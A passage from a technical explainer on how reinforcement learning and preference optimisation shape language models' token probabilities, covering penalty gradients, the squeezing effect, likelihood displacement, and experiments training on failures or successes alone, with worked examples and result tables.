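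None of this means that a model has worked out the rest of its answer in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict later tokens from the hidden states of three models. On general text, the classifiers predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from how common each token is. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) reports a similarly short horizon for precise plans in models' written reasoning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the range depends on the task. Models trained on text from an artificial grammar held mostly short-range information, while models trained to find paths held considerably more about distant tokens.

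Even the ability to predict a few tokens ahead may not come from pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Google's Gemma 2 and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. The features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than other features to predicting up to five tokens further ahead, which again fits the breadcrumbs explanation.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

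In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues give the route through attention a larger role. They ask why GRPO works on long answers without a critic, when classical theory predicts that it would struggle to assign credit. They propose that backpropagation already performs part of the critic's function.

The argument starts from an idealised model whose states and actions are continuous numbers. The action depends smoothly on the state and on some random noise, the next state depends smoothly on both state and action, and the reward is smooth too. Software can then differentiate the reward all the way back to the first step. The signal at each step, called the costate, is the amount by which the remaining reward would change if the state changed slightly:

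cₜ = (slope of the reward at step t) + (slope of state t+1 with respect to state t)ᵀ × cₜ₊₁

ᵀ denotes the matrix transpose. Suppose there are three states, each a single number. The only reward comes at the last step and rises by 2 for each unit increase in the last state, and each transition halves any change. The costates, from last to first, are then 2, 1 and 0.5. This calculation is backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. Averaged over the noise, the costate equals the slope of the value function, which is called the value gradient. A critic predicts how much reward to expect, while the value gradient gives the direction in which to change the state to get more.

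Asadulaev and colleagues then write a similar formula for GRPO in a transformer, where hₜ is the top hidden state at the position that produces token t:

ĉₜ = Aₜ × (slope of log P(yₜ) with respect to hₜ) + (slope of hₜ₊₁ with respect to hₜ)ᵀ × ĉₜ₊₁

The formula leaves out the route from hₜ through the logits and the drawn token into the next position. They argue that this missing term is small when the model is nearly certain which token comes next, and give a bound:

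size of the missing term ≤ C × √(entropy / log of the vocabulary size)

Language models are nearly certain about many tokens, so Asadulaev and colleagues conclude that GRPO stays close to the ideal calculation. They predict that reinforcement learning will help most when a model has both a strong signal of this kind and headroom, meaning that it already sometimes produces better answers.

### Problems with the argument

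The first part holds for the idealised model, but sampled words and exact-match scores cannot change smoothly. The step that connects the idealised model to GRPO also multiplies each token's advantage by that token's own reward. When only the outcome is rewarded, this reward is zero for every token except the last.

The transformer formula has a more basic error. It passes credit from each top-layer hidden state to the previous one, but no later position uses a top-layer hidden state. With the sampled tokens held fixed, the derivative of hₜ₊₁ with respect to hₜ is therefore exactly zero, and the second term disappears. The formula would need to use the lower-layer hidden states, which later positions do use, and include all the earlier positions at once, since attention can skip the ones in between.

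A recurrent network passes its hidden state directly to the next step, along with the new token, so gradients can bypass token sampling, as they can with attention. This contradicts Asadulaev and colleagues' description of attention as a bypass that recurrent networks lack.

The entropy bound is least helpful at high-entropy tokens, where credit matters most. When the model is almost certain of a token, there is hardly any choice to credit. In the failed terminal tasks that Hu and colleagues studied, most of the places annotators blamed were among the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The bound also shrinks slowly as entropy falls. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the square root is 0.33 at an entropy of 1.21 and still 0.14 at an entropy of 0.20. Over a long answer, the errors add up and can grow from step to step.

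Much of the conclusion can be rescued without the idealised model. Treat the stored hidden states of the prefix as adjustable numbers, and apply the log-derivative trick to the text that follows:

slope of expected reward = average of R × (slope of the log-probability of the rest of the answer)

Backpropagation through attention computes the slope on the right, even though it treats the sampled tokens as fixed. If the model wrote the answers itself, the average signal that reaches earlier hidden states is therefore exactly the value gradient, even when the entropy is high.

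However, this is just REINFORCE applied to hidden states instead of weights, and it is equally noisy, so it doesn't solve the original puzzle of why GRPO works with so few samples. The signal also equals the value gradient only when the text is sampled from the model and weighted by reward. If the text is a demonstration and every token has a weight of +1, the signal passed back through attention is the gradient of the demonstration's log-probability, which doesn't depend on reward. The route through attention therefore can't be what distinguishes reinforcement learning from imitation.

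The experiments don't test this route because each answer was a single token, so no credit could pass from a later token to an earlier one. Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, with GRPO for 10 to 30 steps each. The prompt contained one of the labels A, B, C or D, and the model had to repeat it. The reward was the probability of the correct label, chosen because it has a gradient.

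Their score, the signal strength times the headroom, had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from training. The score may be useful for choosing a checkpoint, but headroom could account for some of the correlation. Clay and colleagues had already shown in their experiments with the film quotation that a model's starting probability of success can decide whether it learns. Adding each checkpoint's starting reward to the score gave a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward, which is unsurprising because the final reward is the starting reward plus the improvement.

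They also cite *SofT-GRPO* as a case where direct backpropagation through time beat reinforcement learning. But SofT-GRPO is itself a reinforcement learning method.

A better test would combine this work with that of Wu and colleagues. Researchers could train the same starting model on long reasoning problems with GRPO and with imitation, running each method once normally and once with the gradients through attention blocked. If blocking them reduced the gains from GRPO much more than the gains from imitation, these gradients would be especially important for reinforcement learning.

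## What a penalty does to the model's next-token probabilities

A penalty moves the logits in the opposite direction from imitation, but its effects on the model are not simply the reverse of imitation's.

### The gradient at the logits

Write z for a logit. The softmax formula gives the log-probability of token a as

log P(a) = z(a) − log [sum over all tokens v of exp(z(v))]

The first term adds 1 to the derivative with respect to a's own logit. The second subtracts exp(z(v)) divided by the sum, which is P(v), from the derivative with respect to the logit of every token v, including a. The derivatives are therefore 1 − P(a) for a's own logit and −P(v) for any other token's, as used in the two-token example.

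Imitation and positive advantages push the logits in this direction, and a penalty flips every sign. Either way, the pushes add up to zero.

Suppose a weaker model than the one in the earlier example has written "It is" in answer to the question about Australia's capital. Its probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for "Sydney", 0.3 for "Melbourne", 0.15 for "Canberra" and 0.05 for "called". The token "called" is harmless because the answer could continue "It is called Canberra". The table lists the pushes from three possible updates and the probabilities after adding each set of pushes to the logits once.

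| Next token | Start | Imitate "Canberra": push | After | Penalise "Sydney": push | After | Penalise "called": push | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.500 | −0.50 | 0.328 | −0.50 | 0.324 | +0.50 | 0.579 |
| Melbourne | 0.300 | −0.30 | 0.241 | +0.30 | 0.433 | +0.30 | 0.285 |
| Canberra | 0.150 | +0.85 | 0.380 | +0.15 | 0.186 | +0.15 | 0.122 |
| called | 0.050 | −0.05 | 0.051 | +0.05 | 0.056 | −0.95 | 0.014 |

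Imitating "Canberra" lowers the logit of every alternative, good or bad, in proportion to its probability. This implicit suppression lowers the logit of the harmless "called" as well as those of the wrong cities. The probability of "called" rises very slightly at first, because its logit falls less than theirs, but if training repeats the demonstration, "Canberra" ends up with nearly all the probability and that of "called" falls too.

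Penalising "Sydney" marks it as wrong but doesn't show which other token is right. The penalty pushes up every other token in proportion to its current probability, so "Melbourne" receives 60% of the total push and "Canberra", the correct answer, receives 30%. "Melbourne", which is also wrong, becomes the model's most probable next token.

If the model had written "It is called Sydney", PPO or GRPO might penalise "called", which makes the model more confident in "Sydney". The entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.99, whereas penalising "Sydney" raised it to 1.20. "Canberra" also becomes less likely, even though its logit rises.

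A penalty has little effect on a token whose probability is close to 1. At a probability of 0.99, the push on the token's own logit is only −0.01. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models on failures alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they suggest that this small effect is why penalising whole wrong answers doesn't erase basic knowledge such as grammar.

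Zhu and colleagues differentiate the token's probability instead of its log-probability. This multiplies every push by that probability, so their formula also makes penalties on rare tokens very weak. The push on "called" would be −0.05 × 0.95, or about −0.05. Ordinary PPO and GRPO don't protect rare tokens this way. PPO's first step uses the log-probability gradient, so its push on "called" is the full −0.95.

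### Why repeated penalties are unstable

Imitation pushes up the demonstrated token with strength 1 − P(a), which shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches 1 and the loss approaches its minimum of zero. A penalty lowers log P(a), which has no lower bound, and its push grows stronger as the token becomes less likely. The push on "Sydney" starts at −0.5 and reaches −0.99 when its probability is down to 0.01. Further penalties barely change what the model writes, but they keep changing its weights at nearly full strength. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many such methods only reverse the sign of the learning rate, and so lack the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

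If training applied the penalty on "Sydney" five times, the probability of "Sydney" would fall to 0.002 and that of "Melbourne" would rise to 0.93. "Canberra" would reach 0.20 after two penalties and then drop to 0.06, well below where it started. Once "Sydney" is unlikely, each new penalty mostly raises the probability of whichever alternative is already most likely.

On-policy sampling makes this much less likely. After two penalties on "Sydney", the model outputs "Melbourne" more often, so "Melbourne" starts to be penalized too. After two penalties on each, "Canberra" is the most likely answer, at 0.39. This happens without a demonstration, though it takes four penalties to get about as far as one imitation step. At a probability of 0.002, "Sydney" would appear in only one answer in 500, so it would rarely be penalized.

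Clipping limits a token's own penalty only within each batch, whereas a KL penalty sets a permanent limit. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, restate the known formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift:

best P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(R(y) / β) / (a constant for each prompt)

Any answer that the reference model could write therefore keeps some probability. But the limit can be very loose. If one answer scores a point less than another, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 485 million when β is 0.05, the value in OpenAI's summarisation project.

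Researchers were adding penalties to imitation before RLHF became standard. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck and colleagues tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. They chose unwanted tokens c, typically ones that had already appeared in the text, and added this loss for each:

loss = −log(1 − P(c))

This loss does have a floor, at zero. The push on the unwanted token's logit is −P(c), so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. For "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.5, the push happens to be the same as under the ordinary penalty, but for "called" it is −0.05 instead of −0.95. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a second version, in which the model writes a continuation and training penalises the repeated phrases in it. This version already penalised the model's own mistakes, although a fixed rule identified them.

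### The squeezing effect

The best-studied problems with penalties come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺) / P_ref(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P_ref(y⁻))])

Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer y⁺ and lowers that of the rejected answer y⁻ with equal weight, and this weight shrinks as the gap between them grows. The answers often come from a fixed dataset that other models or people wrote. Several groups noticed that both answers, even the preferred one, became less likely during such training.

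In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked many kinds of answer, including paraphrases and unrelated text, and found that all of them lost probability. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which a penalty on an unlikely token moves probability from almost every other token to the one that was already most likely.

The "called" column in the table is a small case of this, and a short calculation shows when it happens. A token's log-probability changes by the push on its own logit minus the average push, weighted by the probabilities. If training takes a small step to penalise token b, the log-probability of any other token i changes in proportion to

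P(i) + P(b) − S, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens

In the example, S is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.5, which is more than S, so penalising it raises the probability of every other token. When training penalises "called", only "Sydney" gains, because another token needs a probability above 0.365 − 0.05 = 0.315 to do so. S approaches 1 when one token dominates, as is common in a trained language model. Penalising a rare token then lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one.

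Ren and Sutherland prove that penalising a token always raises the probability of the most likely other token. They illustrate the effect in a simple classifier with 50 classes. Penalising the most likely class shifted probability from it to the other likely classes. Penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of all the others, even fairly likely ones.

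They then looked for the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position in the preferred answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token, whether or not it matched the answer. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. Probability was concentrating on tokens that were already the most likely, which could explain why long DPO training sometimes leads to repetitive text.

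This suggests an odd remedy: making the rejected answers more likely before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland trained Qwen1.5-1.8B to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The extra imitation data may have helped in other ways too, but the result is hard to explain if penalties on unlikely answers are harmless.

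### When the preferred answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They showed that it can happen even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

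Their explanation depends on how the network computes logits. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final layer's hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction can cancel much of the negative meaning in the "No" vector.

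Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negative meaning. The hidden state then moves in the direction (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), which changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests, on pairs of answers that each model had written itself. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training penalised one refusal and promoted another. Displacement can therefore happen even when the rejected answers are the model's own rather than unlikely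 text from another source.

Razin and colleagues dispute that the squeezing effect explains displacement. The four-token example illustrates their argument. If "Canberra" is preferred to "called" after the same prefix, the imitation and penalty pushes largely cancel, leaving +1 on "Canberra", −1 on "called" and 0 on the two other cities. The average push is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the log-probability of "Canberra" changes by 1 − 0.10 = +0.90. This change can't be negative whatever the probabilities are, so the preferred token can't lose probability when the hidden state is fixed, as it is in Ren and Sutherland's proof.

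Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the prefixes are identical, but reply that in longer answers the prefixes soon differ, and then the squeezing effect still dominates. Both points seem right, because the "No" and "Never" result needs changes in the hidden state, and most real answers are longer than one token.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a formula that brings the two accounts closer together. Apart from effects at the first token, penalising token b after one prefix changes the log-probability of token a after another in proportion to

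−(similarity of the prediction errors) × (similarity of the hidden states)

A prediction error is a list with 1 for the token in the answer and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. Both similarities are dot products. If the prefixes are the same, the first similarity for two different tokens a and b is S − P(a) − P(b), which is the squeezing formula with its sign reversed. For "Canberra" and "called" it is 0.365 − 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.165, so a penalty on "called" lowers the probability of "Canberra". For "Canberra" and "Sydney" it is −0.285, so a penalty on "Sydney" raises it. The first factor therefore contains the squeezing effect, and the second determines how far the effect spreads to other prefixes.

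In practice, the first factor was mostly positive, so Razin and colleagues left it out and built a score from the hidden states alone, which is higher when the two answers' hidden states are similar. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model answers, and the probabilities of the preferred answers always fell more on sets with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the size of the fall. When they kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO increased refusals instead of reducing them.

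Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a more general condition. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the weights, a small DPO step lowers the preferred answer when

g⁺ · g⁻ > g⁺ · g⁺

The two answers must therefore depend on the weights in similar ways, and the rejected one must have a large enough gradient. Jian and colleagues also trained a small model on the question "11 × 12 = ?", using five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected. The correct answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as intended. But the model's original top answer also became more likely, although it was in neither group.

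### Displacement in GRPO

Because GRPO trains on-policy, it should avoid the worst of the squeezing effect. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether its penalties still limit increases in the probability of correct answers. With each of three models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), they sampled eight answers per mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they restarted from the original weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Then they repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

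With the penalties, many right answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. The gains were often several times larger without the penalties. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right or that gave the correct result in the wrong format. As the formula above would predict, penalising such an answer also penalises the reasoning it shares with right answers.

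However, making the sampled right answers as likely as possible doesn't necessarily make the model better at mathematics. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen-Math-1.5B without penalties, its average score was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. For some questions, penalties even helped raise the probability of the right answers. The case for removing penalties altogether is therefore weak, at least in this experiment.

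Their method, NTHR, instead reduces the penalty on selected tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, it multiplies the two similarities for every token in a right answer and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more penalising that token would lower the right answer's probability. Tokens with high totals were often key reasoning steps that also appeared in right answers. NTHR improved on GRPO in mathematics for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

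This is another way to spare the correct parts of a wrong answer, like rewarding the steps before the first error in *Save the Good Prefix*. NTHR needs no separate grading model, but it needs at least one right answer in the group for comparison. A token that is part of a mistake can still have a high score if the right answers contain similar text, because NTHR doesn't measure correctness.

All these calculations concern a single update or a very short stretch of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against applying them to a whole training run, because the model changes and the penalties interact with reinforcement. They took a model's answers from the end of training and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the gradient from the penalties alone would make those answers more or less likely.

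When training used only penalties, probability taken from the penalised text moved steadily towards the model's final answers. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly opposed the reinforcement and had no stable target. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring by stopping it from settling too early. The measurement fits that view but doesn't prove it, since a gradient that opposes the final answers could also be slowing training down.

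### Weakening penalties on unlikely answers

If the damage comes mainly from pushing down answers that are already unlikely, training could reduce the penalty as an answer becomes rare. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, do this by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. When s is 0.3, the gate is practically 1, so the penalty has its full strength. The gate falls to 0.5 when s is 0.10, to 0.08 when s is 0.05, and to slightly under 0.01 as s approaches zero. Another version sets s to the 10th percentile of these probabilities. Training treats the gate as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by changing it.

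This remedy was compared with others on Pythia-410M, using Anthropic's dialogues. Cal-DPO and IPO are variants of DPO that discourage unlimited growth in the gap between the two answers. The numbers are changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
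| DPO after imitating both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ordinary DPO produced the largest gap but made the preferred answers far less likely. With the gate, the gap was smaller and the preferred answers became more likely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which first trains the model to imitate both answers, did not stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely here, although it had improved the judged quality of answers in their own test on a different model.

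Cal-DPO did almost as well for the preferred answers without a gate. Some of the gate's benefit also comes from stronger reinforcement. Reducing the rejected term makes the gap in the loss smaller, so DPO raises the preferred answer's probability for longer. For models that process images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces the squeezing effect to rejected answers that are too easy and whose gradients stay too large.

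Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on fixed pairs of answers, where very unlikely rejected answers are common. The gate would probably matter less in PPO and GRPO, which penalise only what the model has recently written. But a long answer can contain many individually unlikely tokens, and a gate based on the whole answer's average probability would miss most of them.

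## Training on failures only and on successes only

Calculations for a single update can't show what penalties do over a whole training run, but training one copy of a model only on its wrong answers and another only on its right ones tests this more directly. Zhu and colleagues did this for mathematics and found that penalties alone worked about as well as full reinforcement learning.

### Splitting the reward

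Their checker gave each answer a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The expected reward is therefore

J = P(right) − P(wrong)

where P(right) is the total probability of all right answers to a problem. Training on successes raises the first term, and training on failures lowers the second.

The model trained on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set and wrote eight answers to each problem in a batch. The failures-only run discarded the right answers and gave every token in a wrong answer an advantage of −1. The successes-only run discarded the wrong answers and gave every token in a right answer an advantage of +1. PPO and GRPO used all the answers and a small KL penalty that the other two runs lacked, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

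The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of nearly 100%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

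Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so the usual method is to sample a larger number n, count the right answers c, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two answers out of eight are right, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

### Results of the two halves

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 256 answers per problem:

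| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

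Failures-only training matched or beat the base model at every k up to 256 on these two benchmarks and on a third, AMC23, without ever reinforcing a right answer. Successes-only training raised pass@1 but generally fell below the base model for k above 8, and on MATH it was below it by k = 4. The differences at k = 256 on AIME are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so 6.6 points is two problems.

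The other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers trained and tested it with this thinking mode off. Failures-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the original model with thinking on. The penalties apparently brought out an ability the model already had. Successes-only training did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

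Entropy followed the same pattern. On held-out problems, it stayed close to the base model's level under failures-only training and fell quickly under successes-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

The last row of the table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, the method Zhu and colleagues propose. It uses both rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, but multiplies the rewards by 0.1. It also avoided the decline in performance that penalties alone caused when training went on for hundreds of steps.

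### The same gradient on average

These results are puzzling because the exact gradients for training on successes only and on failures only are equal. P(right) and P(wrong) add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other.

In the four-token example, suppose that only "Canberra" leads to a right answer after "It is". The table lists the push on each logit when training reinforces "Canberra" or penalises one of the other tokens.

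| Token written | Probability | Push on "Sydney" | Push on "Melbourne" | Push on "Canberra" | Push on "called" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (reinforced) | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.85 | −0.05 |
| Sydney (penalised) | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Melbourne (penalised) | 0.30 | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| called (penalised) | 0.05 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
| Average, successes only | | −0.075 | −0.045 | +0.128 | −0.008 |
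| Average, failures only | | −0.075 | −0.045 | +0.128 | −0.008 |

A single penalty on "Sydney" favours "Melbourne" over "Canberra". But the model sometimes writes "Melbourne" too and is penalised for it. On average over all possible samples, penalties alone raise the probability of "Canberra" exactly as much as reinforcement alone would.

The table also explains why the gradient formula that Zhu and colleagues use multiplies by the token's probability, which shrinks the push on "called" from −0.95 to about −0.05. The model writes "called" in only one draw out of 20, so a push of −0.95 in a single update averages about −0.05 over all draws. Penalties on rare tokens are therefore small on average but large when they occur. A program that sampled the token and also multiplied by its probability would count that probability twice. The loss they used in training is based on PPO's probability ratio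 and doesn't include this factor.

If the averages are equal, something else must cause the different results. Clipping breaks the exact equality, and so does dividing each answer's loss by its length, but random sampling probably matters more. Suppose a model always solves a problem and uses each of two equally good methods half the time. Failures-only training makes no update, since there are no failures. Successes-only training reinforces whichever method the model used, and adding that update to the logits once raises the method's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The model is then more likely to use it again, so chance differences can build up until the model almost never uses the other method.

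In REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 corresponds to successes-only training and a baseline of 1 to failures-only training. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that low and high baselines produced different learning curves even when their gradient estimates had the same variance. The policy tended to commit to actions it had already tried when the baseline was low, and to move away from them when it was high. The fall in entropy under successes-only training is consistent with the low-baseline result.

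### Filtered successes as a rival to GRPO

Successes-only training has a longer history under the name rejection sampling. The model writes several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model then imitates the rest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested a version called RAFT, which repeats these steps with fresh answers from the current model. They also tried RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. These are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks:

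| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without penalising any responses. It also learned faster for about the first 100 iterations, but then its entropy fell and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping bound, as DAPO does, kept the entropy higher and improved the later results. RAFT with the probability ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so clipping mattered here, unlike in the RLHF experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues.

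This is consistent with the results on MATH, where successes-only training also came within about two points of GRPO at pass@1. The large losses appeared at higher k, which Xiong and colleagues didn't measure.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that imitating successes need not reduce pass@k. If p is the probability of solving a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging the log-probability gradient over right answers alone gives the gradient of log p instead, which is 1/p times as large. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time thus gets ten times the weight it would have in ordinary reinforcement learning. *RL2ML* (2026) spells out the connection to pass@k:

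∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

This kind of training improves pass@k at every k, at least on average. With N samples per problem, the estimate covers only the terms up to k = N, and a problem with no right answer among its samples gets no update. The weighting requires dividing by each problem's number of right answers. A plain reward of +1 gives every right answer the same weight, so hard problems have less influence.

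### Answers without a right or wrong

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the split outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of Chinese medical questions, RJUA (urology) and CMD (general medicine). No checker can mark such answers right or wrong, so the reward combined format, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning, and a judge model's grade for the reasoning. The model wrote four answers to each question. Those at or above the group's average reward counted as successes, and the rest as failures.

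As in the mathematics experiments, successes-only training lowered entropy quickly and shortened the answers, while failures-only training kept entropy higher and lengthened them. But the reward rose faster with failures-only training here, whereas on MATH the share of right answers rose more slowly with it than with the other methods.

| Training | RJUA: overlap | Similarity | Judge | CMD: overlap | Similarity | Judge |
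|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Successes only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Failures only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

Training on failures only gave the highest word overlap but the lowest grades from the judge on both datasets. On CMD, the judge strongly preferred the successes-only model. A judge's grade probably measures the quality of medical advice better than word overlap does, so these results are less favourable to penalties than the mathematics results. Some of the differences are also small. A second set of results for GRPO on RJUA gives an overlap of 0.301 instead of 0.312, a discrepancy nearly as large as the lead of failures-only training.

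Giving penalties five times the weight of reinforcement produced the best overlap and similarity on RJUA, but not on CMD. Zeng and colleagues therefore let the weight on successes vary with entropy:

weight = 0.2 × (current entropy / initial entropy)

The weight on successes falls when the model's answers become too uniform, which gives penalties more influence, and rises when entropy gets too high. This kept entropy stable, whereas it collapsed under GRPO and exploded under failures-only training. The average score was only slightly higher, at 0.664 compared with 0.662 for failures alone, and it excludes the judge's grades.

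The explosion may be partly due to defining failure as a reward below the group average. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, some answers fall below the average however good the model gets, so the penalties continue. With a right-or-wrong checker, they would stop once the model stopped making mistakes.

### When penalties alone fail

Two replications in mathematics and logic used more varied models and tasks. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) trained three models for 300 steps, with DAPO as the baseline. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes only or failures only raised the training reward, but less than training on both. Training on failures only matched DAPO's pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse when trained on either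 alone.

The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in both cases. With successes only, it learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. With failures only, its reward rose and fell without lasting progress, and it eventually wrote strings of garbled characters, because repeated penalties had moved probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common.

This also complicates the claim that penalties help a model discover new reasoning. Tang and colleagues measured discovery as the share of short word sequences that did not appear in earlier answers, and failures-only training scored highest. But this measure also counts garbled text as new.

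Training on both successes and failures, with more weight on penalties, was more reliable. The best ratio tested was two to one in favour of penalties. Weighted-REINFORCE, which uses a ratio of ten to one, beat DAPO by about one point on average for each of the three models tested.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied task familiarity by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of artificial logic puzzles that neither model could solve at first.

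| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Both halves (DAPO) | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
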